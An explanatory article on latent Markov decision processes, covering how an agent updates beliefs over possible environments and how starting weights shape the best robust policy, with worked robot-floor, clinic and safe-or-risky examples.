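# Latent Markov decision processes: how the starting weights over possible environments shape a robust policy

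## An unknown environment treated as a draw from a family

A latent Markov decision process, or latent MDP, is a mathematical model of an agent that must act step by step without knowing which environment it is in. The agent has a list of the environments it might face and a weight for each. Before the first step, one environment is drawn at random according to these weights, and it stays fixed until the episode ends. Researchers have applied the model to medical treatment, websites that serve unknown visitors, and the management of endangered species. It also fits a robot that trains in simulation and then has to work on a real floor.

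Usually no single policy is best in every possible environment, so a policy meant to be robust does worse in some environments in order to do better in others. The weights determine how much each environment counts in that tradeoff. People often set them equal, sometimes for a reason and sometimes only because the model requires weights.

### One known environment

An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) describes a single environment, such as a floor across which a wheeled robot carries a load. The robot's *state* is whatever matters about the present moment, here its position and speed. Its *actions* are to accelerate, coast or brake. For each state and action, the *transition probabilities* give the chance of every possible next state. On a slippery floor, for example, braking at speed is likely to lead to a skid. At each step the robot receives a *reward*, a number that is high when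 the load arrives and low when the robot hits a wall. An episode lasts H steps, where H is the *horizon*. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot reached that state.

A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a general form, in which a policy takes the whole history of states, actions and rewards, together with the current state, and returns a probability for each action. The *value* of a policy is the average total reward it earns over an episode. When the transition probabilities and rewards are known, finding the policy with the highest value is a *planning* problem, and the best policy needs only the current state and the number of steps left. A policy that uses only these is *memoryless*.

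None of this works if the designer doesn't know the floor's friction. The states and actions are the same on dry concrete and wet tile, but the transition probabilities differ, and the robot has no friction sensor.

### The definition

A latent MDP contains one MDP for each floor the robot might meet. *RL for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a set of M environments with the same states, actions and horizon. Each environment m has its own transition probabilities T_m, reward probabilities R_m and initial state distribution ν_m. The definition also includes weights w_1, …, w_M, which are probabilities that sum to one. At the start of every episode, environment m is drawn with probability w_m. The agent sees states and rewards as they occur, but never m.

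Write V_m(π) for the value of policy π in environment m:

$$V_m(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_m^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t\Big]$$

The agent's problem is to find the policy with the highest weighted average value,

$$V^* = \max_{\pi} \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m \, V_m(\pi)$$

The same π appears in every term of the sum. The agent can't use one policy for dry floors and another for wet ones, because it can't tell at the outset which floor it is on. But the maximum runs over *history-dependent* policies, which can react to everything the agent has seen so far in the episode. A skid on the first braking is part of the history, and a good policy will treat the floor differently afterwards. (The agent's weights over the family after such evidence are its *belief*.)

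Friction is continuous, so a family of two floors, or of twenty, is an approximation. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) uses a small finite family and treats infinitely many environments as an extension of the model. Most of the theory assumes finite M.

The weights can be read as frequencies or as degrees of belief. If a warehouse company sends the robot to a new site every day, and three sites in ten have wet floors, then w_wet = 0.3 is a frequency, and the weighted average is what the company will earn per day in the long run. If there is one robot and one floor, w_wet = 0.3 is a degree of belief, and a bad result is not averaged out over later episodes. The formula and the optimal policy are the same under both readings, but the case for maximising an average is more straightforward when the weights are frequencies.

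### The gap

The weighted average says how a policy does over the family as a whole. For a single environment the natural measure is how much the policy loses by not knowing where it is. If π*_m is the best policy for environment m, the *gap* of a policy π in that environment is

$$\mathrm{Gap}_m(\pi) = V_m(\pi^*_m) - V_m(\pi)$$

Suppose the robot's family of environments has two floors, one dry and one wet, with equal weights, and that the best policy is to drive fast on the dry floor and slowly on the wet one.

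| Policy | Value, dry | Value, wet | Average | Gap, dry | Gap, wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive fast | 10 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Drive slowly | 7 | 6 | 6.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Brake once to test the floor, then choose | 9 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

The third policy is the best of the three on average, although it is not the best on either floor. The test reduces its return by one unit on each floor.

Maximising the average value is equivalent to minimising the average gap, as Su and Petrik (2024) point out in *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming*. The average gap is the weighted average of the best values, here 8, minus the policy's average value. The weighted average of the best values doesn't depend on the policy, so ranking policies from smallest to largest average gap (1, 1.5, 2) also ranks them from highest to lowest average value. This equivalence holds only for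 averages. A policy with the smallest average gap can still have a large gap in an environment with a small weight.

Many papers call the gap "regret", and roboticists call it the "sim-to-real gap" when the family is in a simulator and the environment is physical. Papers measure regret against different ideals. Hallak and colleagues compare with an all-knowing agent that applies the right policy for the true environment from the first step. They note that total regret by this standard must keep growing in proportion to the number of episodes, because the agent loses some reward in every new episode before it has identified the environment. Kwon and colleagues compare with the best policy that an agent that doesn't know m could follow, or with the best approximation to it that a planning algorithm can find. A learner can bring its average regret per episode to zero by this second standard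 and still have a positive gap in every environment. In the table, the third policy would have no regret by the second standard (if no agent that doesn't know m can do better) and a gap of 1 by the first.

### What is hidden, and for how long

A latent MDP is a special case of a *partially observable* MDP (POMDP), a model in which the agent sees only part of the state, or sees it through noise. The full state is the pair (m, s), and the agent observes s but not m. The case is special because m never changes. *MOMDPs* (Chadès, Carwardine and colleagues, 2012) states this as the assumption that the hidden part of the state keeps its value with probability one at every transition, whatever the agent does.

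One could also combine all the environments into a single large MDP with states (m, s). Hallak and colleagues object that this hides the structure, since the large MDP would consist of M pieces with no transitions between them. Keeping M sets of transition probabilities over one set of states is more compact.

Three neighbouring models differ from the latent MDP only in what the agent sees of m or in when m changes.

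If the agent can see m at the start of the episode, the problem splits into M ordinary MDPs. The robot reads "wet" off a sign and follows the wet-floor policy. The term "contextual MDP" covers both this case and the one where m is hidden. Hallak and colleagues, who introduced the term, allow the context to be visible or latent, then study the latent case. Kwon and colleagues distinguish their own model from contextual decision processes, in which the agent gets the context as side information before it acts.

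If chance draws a new m at every step, independently of the past, the difficulty disappears as well, for a different reason. The agent then faces a single ordinary MDP whose transition probabilities are the weighted averages

$$\bar{T}(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m \, T_m(s' \mid s,a)$$

and there is nothing to find out, since whatever the agent learned about the last m tells it nothing about the next. Say that braking causes a skid with probability 0.1 on the dry floor and 0.9 on the wet one, with equal weights. The first braking causes a skid with probability 0.5 under either model. Three skids in three brakings have probability 0.125 if the floor changes each time, and (0.1³ + 0.9³)/2 = 0.365 if it was drawn once. The difference is what an adaptive policy lives on. Su and Petrik describe planning in the averaged MDP as the simplest approximate method for the multi-model problem, and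 one can see from the example what it throws away. Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*, make a similar complaint about worst-case methods in which the environment may change independently from round to round: their guarantees are valid but tend to be far too pessimistic, since they make no use of what the history reveals.

Between these extremes, the hidden part may drift during the episode. *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* (2022) covers a context that changes value according to its own Markov process, and Feng, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Ada-Diffuser*, study hidden factors such as a wind that changes while a simulated robot walks. A floor that dries while the robot crosses it is another example. The latent MDP is the wrong model for it, because an agent that assumes m is fixed keeps relying on outdated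 evidence.

### Several names for one model

The idea is older than any of its current names, and researchers in several fields developed it independently. This makes the literature harder to search, but the differences between the versions are informative, especially about the weights.

Ecologists had long planned by assuming that one of a few candidate models described a population's true dynamics. Chadès and colleagues formalized this approach in 2012 as the *hidden-model MDP*. They applied it to the Gouldian finch, a threatened bird of northern Australia. The state was whether the local population had a low or high chance of persisting, and the managers could do nothing, improve fire and grazing management, control feral cats or put up nesting boxes. Four experts each supplied a model of how the finches would respond. This is a latent MDP with M = 4, and Chadès and colleagues initially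 treated each expert as equally likely to be right. Because there is only one such population to manage, these weights can only be degrees of belief.

Raskin and Sankur came from formal verification, the branch of computer science concerned with proving that systems meet their specifications. Their *multiple-environment MDP* puts no weights on the environments. In their example, a doctor needs one course of treatment for two populations of patients whom no test can tell apart. In each population, the treatment has to bring the patient to a good state with at least the probability required for that population. They separated the model from POMDPs in general because several questions that no algorithm can decide for POMDPs become decidable when the hidden part is a fixed environment. The name is still in use, for example in the title of *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*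 (2026).

Hallak and colleagues use the example of a website whose visitors arrive without a profile. The site has to infer something about a visitor's age, location or device from the pages they open, while already choosing what to show them. Hallak and colleagues also do not assume a distribution over the family. The context of each episode can be random, chosen by an adversary, or determined in any other way.

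Steimle, Kaufman and Denton (2021), in *Multi-model Markov decision processes*, wanted one treatment policy for blood pressure and cholesterol, but the published models of cardiovascular risk conflict, so they used those models as the family. Their *multi-model MDP* puts a weight on each model and maximises the weighted performance, the same objective as above. Much of the work under this name looks only for memoryless policies, which are easier to explain and to put into practice. This can exclude the best policy, which may depend on the history. Denton (2023) lists this among the basic properties of the model.

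Kwon and colleagues introduced the name *latent MDP* for the version in which the agent goes through many episodes and has to learn the environments themselves. They list some earlier names, including "concurrent MDP" and "multitask RL" (reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward).

### Equal weights, and the other "initialisation"

*Uniform initialisation* of a latent MDP gives each of the M environments the same starting weight, w_m = 1/M. These weights set the agent's initial belief, which can change once the episode begins. Domain randomization, which trains a robot in a simulator whose friction and other parameters change from one episode to the next, amounts to the same thing when every setting is equally likely.

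The starting weights can be equal, but Su and Petrik also name expert judgement and statistical estimates from data as sources. Kwon and colleagues use equal weights throughout, but they say that this is "only for the ease of presentation" and that their algorithmic ideas and main results don't depend on it. Those results concern how many episodes it takes to learn a good policy, so they don't show that equal weights are the right ones or that the best policy stays the same when the weights change. In the robot example, giving the dry floor a weight of 0.9 reverses the order of the two policies, with driving fast averaging 9.2 and testing first 8.6.

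The same paper also uses "initialization" to mean the learning algorithm's first guess at the transition and reward probabilities when these are unknown. The algorithm improves this guess episode by episode, estimating which environment probably produced each episode and updating that environment's model accordingly, a procedure known as expectation-maximisation (EM). In an experiment with seven environments, fifteen states, three actions and a horizon of thirty steps, Kwon and colleagues found that a poor first guess left the algorithm stuck with wrong models and an inferior policy. With a good first guess, it did as well as a learner that was given the identity of the environment after each episode. Removing "the need for initialization", as their abstract puts it, means removing the need for this first guess, while the starting weights remain part of the model.

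Uniform starting weights are a reasonable default, but the algorithm fails if its first guess makes all M environment models identical. Every episode is then equally probable under each model, so every model receives the same update and the algorithm never learns to tell them apart.

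## How the best policy identifies the environment while it acts

Once the episode begins, every outcome shifts the agent's belief towards the environments in which that outcome was more likely. The agent therefore has reason to choose an action both for its reward and because the outcome may help identify the environment.

### Updating the belief

Write b_t(m) for the weight on environment m just before the agent acts at step t. The initial state s_1 already counts as evidence, because the environments may differ in where their episodes start. Kwon and colleagues give the full recursion:

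$$b_1(m) = \frac{w_m\,\nu_m(s_1)}{\sum_{k} w_k\,\nu_k(s_1)}, \qquad b_{t+1}(m) = \frac{b_t(m)\,T_m(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,R_m(r_t\mid s_t,a_t)}{\sum_{k} b_t(k)\,T_k(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,R_k(r_t\mid s_t,a_t)}$$

The agent updates its weights over the possible environments using Bayes' rule. It multiplies each environment's weight by the probability of the observed next state and reward in that environment. It then divides the products by their sum so that the weights again add up to one.

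The braking robot from the earlier example skids with probability 0.1 on a dry floor and 0.9 on a wet one, and it starts with equal weights on the two. If it brakes and skids, multiplying each weight by the probability of a skid gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for wet and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for dry. Dividing by their sum of 0.50 gives beliefs of 0.9 and 0.1. After a second skid, the products are 0.81 and 0.01, and the belief in the wet floor rises to 0.988. If the second stop is clean instead, both products are 0.09 and the beliefs return to 0.5 each.

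The agent's policy doesn't appear in the formula. The policy depends only on the history, so the probability of choosing a given action after a given history is the same in every environment and cancels. The belief doesn't change after an outcome that is equally likely in every environment. If an outcome is impossible in some environment, that environment's weight drops to zero and stays there.

For a continuous quantity such as friction, one can divide the range into a grid and treat each value as a separate environment. *Bayesian Policy Optimization for Model Uncertainty* (2018) does this for robots with unknown physical parameters. It also points out that a belief only has to be accurate enough to lead to the right action.

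### Why the state and the belief are enough

The history gets longer with every step, but the best policy needs only two things from it, the current state and the current belief. To see why, consider the probability of the next outcome given everything so far, written h_t:

$$P(s', r \mid h_t, a) = \sum_{m} b_t(m)\,T_m(s'\mid s_t,a)\,R_m(r\mid s_t,a)$$

Each environment is Markov, so if the agent knew m, nothing before s_t would matter. The past is otherwise useful only for inferring m, and b_t already contains that information. The next belief follows from b_t and the new outcome, so the same argument applies at every later step. For example, the robot ends up with the same belief whether it skids and then stops cleanly or does so in the reverse order. If it also ends up in the same state, the same plan is best from there on.

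*Projected Dynamic Programming for Sequential Quantum State Discrimination* (2026) gives a similar proof for a physical version of the problem, in which an agent chooses measurements to find out which of M quantum states it has. The idea is much older. *The Wasserstein Believer* (2023) credits a 1965 paper by Åström with belief states, and Kaelbling and colleagues (1998) with the result that belief states can replace the history.

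The pair (s, b) therefore behaves like the state of an ordinary, fully observed MDP. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) uses the established name, *belief MDP*, and calls its optimal policy *Bayes optimal*. When the belief is about the environment itself, another common name is *Bayes-adaptive MDP*, which *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration* (2020) takes from Duff (2002).

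An ordinary MDP yields to a *Bellman equation*, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it. Here the equation runs over states and beliefs:

$$V_t(s,b) = \max_{a} \sum_{m} b(m) \sum_{s',r} T_m(s'\mid s,a)\,R_m(r\mid s,a)\,\big[\,r + V_{t+1}(s',b')\,\big]$$

Here b′ is the belief after the update for the outcome (s′, r), and V_{H+1} = 0 because nothing follows the last step. One starts at the last step and works backwards. Kwon and colleagues note that this calculation makes sense only over beliefs and not over the observed states alone. A state has no single value while the agent doesn't know which environment it is in. (Beliefs form a continuum, which makes the equation hard to solve for large families.)

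In an ordinary MDP, an action matters through the reward r and the next state s′. In the equation above, it also matters through the next belief b′, which captures the value of what the action reveals about the environment. The agent therefore needs no separate exploration bonus. If two actions give the same reward and lead to the same states, the agent should prefer the one whose information helps it choose better later.

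Within the model, information can't hurt the agent on average. If the agent fixes a plan for the remaining steps, its expected reward is the sum over m of b(m) times what the plan earns in environment m, which is linear in the weights. The best attainable value is the maximum of many such linear functions, so it is convex in b. Averaged over the possible outcomes, the next belief equals the present one. Convexity then implies that the expected value after an observation is at least as high as the value at the present belief. It is higher only if some outcome would change what the agent does.

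### A safe option and a risky one

In a small example, the agent acts for H = 10 steps in a single state, so only its belief changes. At every step it chooses between a safe option and a risky one. The safe option always gives a reward of 0.5. The risky option always gives a reward of 1 in the good environment and 0 in the bad one. Each environment has a starting weight of 1/2.

An agent that knew which environment it was in would take the risky option ten times in the good environment, earning 10, and the safe option ten times in the bad one, earning 5. Its average is (10 + 5)/2 = 7.5, and no policy for the latent MDP can do better.

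Now suppose the agent doesn't know. One trial of the risky option settles the question, because the belief in the good environment goes from 1/2 to either 1 or 0. If the trial pays 1, the agent continues with the risky option and earns 1 + 9 = 10. If it pays 0, the agent switches and earns 0 + 9 × 0.5 = 4.5. The average is

$$\tfrac12 (1 + 9) + \tfrac12 (0 + 4.5) = 7.25$$

The Bellman equation confirms that this is the best the agent can do. The alternative at the first step is the safe option, which gives a reward of 0.5 and leaves the belief at 1/2 with nine steps to go. Testing at the second step then gives an expected reward of ½ × 9 + ½ × 4 = 6.5 over those nine steps, for a total of 7. Each further step of delay lowers the expected total by another 0.25, because every safe step before the trial loses 0.5 in the good environment and waiting doesn't reduce the 0.5 that the trial loses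 in the bad one.

A memoryless policy can't use what earlier steps revealed about the environment. Suppose it takes the risky option at step t with probability p_t, fixed in advance. Its expected reward at that step is p_t × 1 + (1 − p_t) × 0.5 in the good environment and (1 − p_t) × 0.5 in the bad one. The average of the two is 0.5 for every p_t, so every memoryless policy earns 5 on average over ten steps.

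| Policy | Value, good | Value, bad | Average | Gap, good | Gap, bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Always risky | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Fair coin at each step | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Risky once, then follow the answer | 10 | 4.5 | 7.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Knows the environment | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 0 | 0 |

At even weights the risky option has an expected payoff of 0.5 on the first step, the same as the safe one, so the whole improvement from 5 to 7.25 comes from the information. With probability 1/2 the agent learns that it can earn 1 rather than 0.5 on each of the nine remaining steps, and half of 4.5 is 2.25. Not knowing the environment still costs it something. It loses 0.5 in the bad environment and nothing in the good one, where the test is also the best action. (With a low enough weight on the good environment, the test would stop being worthwhile.)

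### What a policy without memory gives up

The shortfall grows with the length of the episode. Over H steps, a policy that tests once earns (3H − 1)/4 on average and a memoryless policy earns H/2. The difference is (H − 1)/4, or 2.25 for ten steps and 24.75 for a hundred. Su and Petrik prove more generally that in some families, every memoryless policy earns less than the best history-dependent one by an amount proportional to the horizon.

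Kwon and colleagues note, though, that the best memoryless policy earns at least 1/M of the optimum, which limits the loss. This holds when rewards are never negative, because the optimum can't exceed the sum, over the M environments, of each environment's weight times the best value in it. The largest term is at least 1/M of that sum, and the agent can secure it by always following the best policy for that environment. In the example, the guarantee is 3.625 and memoryless policies earn 5. With fifty environments, the guarantee is only 2% of the optimum.

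Whether a policy counts as memoryless depends on what the designer includes in the state. *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* (Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) handles rewards that depend on the hidden environment by making the last reward part of the next state. In the safe-or-risky problem, this would let a nominally memoryless policy earn 7.25 by taking the risky option at the start and after every payoff of 1, and the safe option otherwise. This works because one payoff from the risky option is enough to identify the environment. When payoffs are noisy, the last one is not enough, and the agent needs the belief or the history from which to compute it.

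A policy without memory sometimes does best by randomizing its actions. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) study an agent that has to label a picture of a piece of clothing. Each wrong guess carries a penalty of 1, and the agent keeps guessing until it is right. Suppose a picture is a shirt with probability 0.8 and a coat with probability 0.2. The best policy guesses "shirt" and, if that is wrong, "coat", for an expected penalty of 0.2. A policy that sees only the picture and always guesses "shirt" will never be right one time in five. Ghosh and colleagues show that the best policy that sees only the picture guesses each label with probability proportional to the square root of the label's own probability. In this example, it guesses "shirt" two times in three, and its expected penalty is 0.8.

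In their experiment, an agent trained with a standard algorithm repeated its wrong guesses on new pictures. It did worse than two variants, one that guessed at random after an error and one that worked by elimination, although all three performed equally well in training. By contrast, a policy that takes the belief as input never has to randomise. *Information-directed sampling for bandits* (2025) notes that the optimal policy in general maps each belief to a single action.

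### Noisy evidence and the time it takes

A single observation rarely settles the question. To see how evidence accumulates, divide the belief update for environment i by the update for environment j. The denominators cancel. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

$$\log\frac{b_{t+1}(i)}{b_{t+1}(j)} = \log\frac{w_i}{w_j} + \log\frac{\nu_i(s_1)}{\nu_j(s_1)} + \sum_{k=1}^{t} \log\frac{T_i(s_{k+1}\mid s_k,a_k)\,R_i(r_k\mid s_k,a_k)}{T_j(s_{k+1}\mid s_k,a_k)\,R_j(r_k\mid s_k,a_k)}$$

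The left side is the *log posterior odds*, and the right side is the sum of the log prior odds, a term for the initial state, and one *log-likelihood ratio* for every step. The starting weights can favor one environment, but they enter the sum only once, while the evidence can keep growing for as long as the episode lasts.

Each time the robot brakes, a skid adds log 9, about 2.2, to the log odds of wet against dry, and a clean stop subtracts the same amount. On a wet floor, where nine brakings in ten end in a skid, the average gain is 0.8 × 2.2, or about 1.76 per braking. Going from even odds to 99 to 1 takes 4.6, which is roughly three brakings. If the robot starts with a weight of only 0.01 on the wet floor, it needs about the same evidence just to reach even odds.

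If the floors are more alike, with skid probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55, a skid adds only 0.2, clean stops nearly balance the skids, and the average gain falls to 0.02 per braking. Reaching 99 to 1 then takes about 230 brakings. Reducing the difference in skid probability by a factor of eight, from 0.8 to 0.1, makes identification take almost ninety times as long.

The inverse square is the general rule for small separations. Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues consider an agent that picks the environment with the highest log starting weight plus log-likelihood. Suppose that in every state, and for every action, any two environments differ by at least δ in total variation (the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of next states). After n transitions the agent's chance of being wrong is then at most

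$$M\,e^{-\delta^2 n/2}$$

It follows that the number of steps needed for an error of at most ε is of the order of log(M/ε)/δ². The size of the family matters only through its logarithm, so adding environments is cheap as long as they stay well apart. The bound is generous. For the first pair of floors and an error of 1%, it asks for 17 brakings, whereas a majority vote over five is already wrong less than 1% of the time. (Kwon and colleagues measure separation by the L1 distance, which is twice the total variation, so values of δ from different papers aren't directly comparable.)

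Separation in every state and for every action is a strong assumption, and the safe-or-risky problem violates it. The safe option gives a reward of 0.5 in both environments, so its log-likelihood ratio is zero, and an agent that always chooses it never changes its belief. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) make a much weaker assumption in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, that any two environments have at least one state and action where the next-state probabilities differ by δ. In the simple strategy they describe, the agent goes to the states where the environments differ, tries the actions that distinguish them until only one candidate is left, and then follows the best policy for that environment. The time needed to identify the environment includes the time to reach those states.

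Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues also weaken the assumption by measuring separation along the trajectories that a particular policy produces. Two environments can then be far apart under one policy but indistinguishable under another. For example, a robot that coasts learns little about friction compared with one that brakes often.

Identifying the environment is useful only where the answer would change what the agent does. If coasting is the best policy on both floors, the robot has a gap of zero on each without ever finding out which floor it is on. The Bellman equation accounts for this automatically. A strategy that always identifies the environment first may lose reward gathering information it doesn't need.

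### Two kinds of averaging that go wrong

One way to avoid beliefs is to average the environments into a single MDP at the start and solve that. Another is to solve each environment separately and average the policies.

In the averaged version of the safe-or-risky problem, the risky option pays 1 or 0 with equal probability, independently at each step. Both options then have an expected payoff of 0.5, and every policy appears to be worth 5. The planner has no reason to test the risky option because its past payoffs don't help predict later ones. If the safe option paid 0.51, the planner would choose it at every step and earn 5.1. Testing the risky option once would earn an average of (10 + 9 × 0.51)/2, or about 7.3, in the original problem.

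The mistake in the averaged MDP is keeping the starting weights for the whole episode, not averaging itself. The Bellman equation over beliefs also uses averaged probabilities, but they change as the posterior changes. *Experimentation Platforms Meet Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this construction, which adds the posterior to the state and averages the transitions and rewards over it.

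How much this reduces the return varies from problem to problem. Su and Petrik compared planning in the averaged MDP with their own method, which also produces memoryless policies but reweights the environments for each state and time step. The current state is evidence about the environment, since some environments lead there more often than others. For example, a robot against the wall at step three is probably on the wet floor. In a pest-control problem with 100 candidate models and 50 steps, planning in the averaged MDP gave a mean return of −2147, compared with −1067 for their method and −882 for an agent that knew the model. The two methods tied in an inventory problem and an HIV treatment problem.

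Averaging the policies does no better in the example. The best policy for the good environment always takes the risk, and the best policy for the bad one always plays safe. An agent that flips a coin between them earns 5, whether it flips once per episode or at every step. *Posterior sampling* improves on this by drawing an environment from the agent's current belief and acting as if it were the true one. If the agent draws again at every step, it earns 7.00 on average, a quarter of a point less than the Bayes-optimal policy. It never chooses an action to learn which environment it is in, so it tends to spend a step or two playing safe before it happens to take the risk. *VariBAD* (2019) shows the same difference in a five-by-five grid with a goal hidden in a random cell, where the Bayes-optimal policy outperforms posterior sampling.

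The loss can be much larger than a quarter of a point, because the best policy may need an action that is not optimal in any of the environments. Ghosh and colleagues prove that this can happen and illustrate it with a robotic zookeeper that has to find the otters. A robot that knew how to read the zoo's map would go straight to the right enclosure. Looking through the windows works only 95% of the time, so it is worse than using the map if the robot knows the correct reading, whatever that reading is, but it can still be the better choice if the robot is unsure.

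In a variant of the safe-or-risky problem, the risky option gives a reward of −5 in the bad environment, and a third option, *inspect*, gives 0 and reveals the environment. Inspecting gives less reward than the risky option in the good environment and less than the safe option in the bad one, so neither environment's best policy ever inspects, and no mixture of those policies does either. Yet inspecting first and then choosing the better option for the revealed environment earns an average of (9 + 4.5)/2 = 6.75, compared with 5 for always playing safe and 4.75 for trying the risky option first to identify the environment.

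## How the starting weights change the best policy

The calculations for the safe-or-risky problem all used a starting weight of 1/2 for the good environment. If that weight is 0.05 instead, the best policy over ten steps is to take the safe option every time. Trying the risky option once would still reveal which environment the agent is in, but the expected loss from trying it now outweighs the expected gain. Whether this result is sensible depends on where the 0.05 came from.

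### Two readings of the weights

The starting weights may be frequencies or degrees of belief, and whether equal weights can be a mistake depends on which they are. *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret* (Androulakis and Dimitrakakis, 2014) and *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) both draw this distinction.

For example, a clinic might see each patient ten times. The standard treatment gives a benefit of 0.5 per visit, and a new drug gives 1 to patients who respond to it and 0 to everyone else. Nobody can identify the responders in advance, but the clinic's records show that one patient in twenty is a responder. Trying the drug once on every patient, and continuing only where it works, yields 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 4.5 = 4.775 per patient, while the standard treatment alone yields 5. Planning with equal weights would be an error here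 because the clinic knows the right ones. It would expect 7.25 per patient from trying the drug, but would get 0.225 less than with the standard treatment.

The managers of the Gouldian finch had no such records, so the weights were a design choice. They set how much performance under one expert's model the managers would give up to do better under another's. *Robust Bayesian reinforcement learning through tight lower bounds* (2011) states that the Bayes-optimal policy is optimal assuming the environment was drawn at random according to the starting weights, but may not be the best policy for the actual environment.

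Many applications fall between the two cases. In clinical trials, the prior may come from historical data or expert opinion, but the convention is to treat every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely (Jacko, 2019, *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*). In the standard model, this is equivalent to having already seen one success and one failure on each treatment. Counting imaginary patients in this way helps show how strong a prior is. A prior equivalent to two successes and eighteen failures starts with an estimated success rate of 0.1. If the true rate is 0.6, the clinic has to treat about 80 real patients before the estimate reaches 0.5.

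### Where the best policy changes

A fixed policy has a fixed value in each environment, so the weighted average of those values is linear in the weights. In the robot example, let w be the weight on the dry floor. Driving fast averages 2 + 8w, driving slowly averages 6 + w, and braking once to test the floor averages 5 + 4w. The best of the three policies is the one with the highest average at the given w.

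| Weight on the dry floor | Best of the three policies | Average value | Gap, dry | Gap, wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Drive slowly | 6 + w | 3 | 0 |
| Between 1/3 and 3/4 | Brake once, then choose | 5 + 4w | 1 | 1 |
| Above 3/4 | Drive fast | 2 + 8w | 0 | 4 |

The optimal value is the maximum of such lines, which makes it convex in the starting weights, just as it is convex in the belief. If the states, actions, rewards and steps are all finite in number, there are only finitely many deterministic history-dependent policies, and for any weights at least one of them is optimal. The optimal value therefore consists of finitely many straight pieces, as Androulakis and Dimitrakakis note. The best policy stays the same along each piece and changes at the corners. (With more than two environments the pieces are flat faces, but the argument is the same.)

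A rough idea of the weights can therefore be enough for a designer. The robot should test the floor whether dry floors make up 40% or 70% of the sites, just as it should with equal weights, so the designer doesn't need to find out which figure is right.

Near a corner, a small change in w hardly affects the average value, because the two lines cross there, but it can change the gaps sharply. Raising w from 0.74 to 0.76 switches the robot from testing to driving fast, and its gap on the wet floor goes from 1 to 4. This matters a lot if there is only one floor and the designer chose w to make the robot robust. It hardly matters if w is a frequency, since the two policies earn almost the same over many days.

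Kleine Buening and colleagues describe the same picture geometrically. If an agent keeps the policy that is optimal at one set of weights while the weights vary, the policy's value follows a straight line that touches the optimal curve at the original weights and never rises above it. The distance below the curve is the loss from planning with the wrong weights. Another straight line, above the curve, shows the average that an agent would earn if someone told it the environment. For the robot this is 6 + 4w. It exceeds the optimal value by 3w when w is below 1/3, by 1 in the middle range and by 4 − 4w above 3/4, so learning which floor it is adds little when one floor is nearly certain.

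### The weight at which a test pays for itself

In the safe-or-risky problem, let w be the weight on the good environment. Testing once and following the answer earns H in the good environment and (H − 1)/2 in the bad one. Always playing safe earns H/2 in both. Testing is better when

$$wH + (1-w)\,\frac{H-1}{2} > \frac{H}{2}, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad w > \frac{1}{H+1}$$

The test gains 0.5 on each of H steps if the environment is good and loses 0.5 once if it is bad, so it is worth running when the weight on the good environment is above 1/(H+1). This threshold is 1/2 for one step, 1/11 for ten steps and 1/101 for a hundred. An agent that considered only the next reward would run the test only if that weight were above 1/2, however long the episode was.

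An agent below the threshold doesn't test later either, because playing safe doesn't change the agent's weight, while the threshold, which is 1/(n + 1) with n steps left, rises as the episode runs out. If the environment is good, the agent earns 5 instead of 10 and finishes with the belief it started with. A reader of the episode's record would find no sign of a mistake, since every reward was the one the agent expected.

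The threshold can remain even when time is unlimited. Many models let the episode run forever but multiply each successive reward by another factor of γ, a discount factor slightly below 1. The condition for testing then becomes w > (1 − γ)/(2 − γ). For γ = 0.99, the threshold is again 1/101.

Whether an agent that never tests is a bad learner depends on the standard for exploration, and *Learning is planning* (2012) contrasts two. PAC-MDP algorithms (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") have guarantees for every possible environment, so they over-explore. A near-Bayes-optimal algorithm explores the right amount according to its prior. Jacko finds a similar split among researchers on bandit problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. One school prioritizes identifying the better option, while two others value learning according to the horizon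 or the discount factor.

The Bayesian standard is clearly right for the clinic, where one patient in twenty responds and there are ten visits, so the correct decision is not to try the drug. The case for it is weaker when 0.05 is a guess about a single environment. If that environment is good, never testing has a gap of 5, whereas testing has a gap of at most 0.5. A designer who never tests, but has no particular reason to prefer 0.05 to 0.10, accepts the larger gap with very little justification.

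An experiment in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) shows the same dependence in an agent that learns partly from an expert. The agent has to reach a treasure room and can first listen for clues. The expert already knows the way and walks straight there, so its demonstrations don't show how much listening is worthwhile. The agent has to rely on its prior over the unknown rewards to decide this. The researchers varied the mean of this prior and measured how long the agent listened and how often it reached the treasure. Its behaviour matched the Bayes-optimal policy for each prior.

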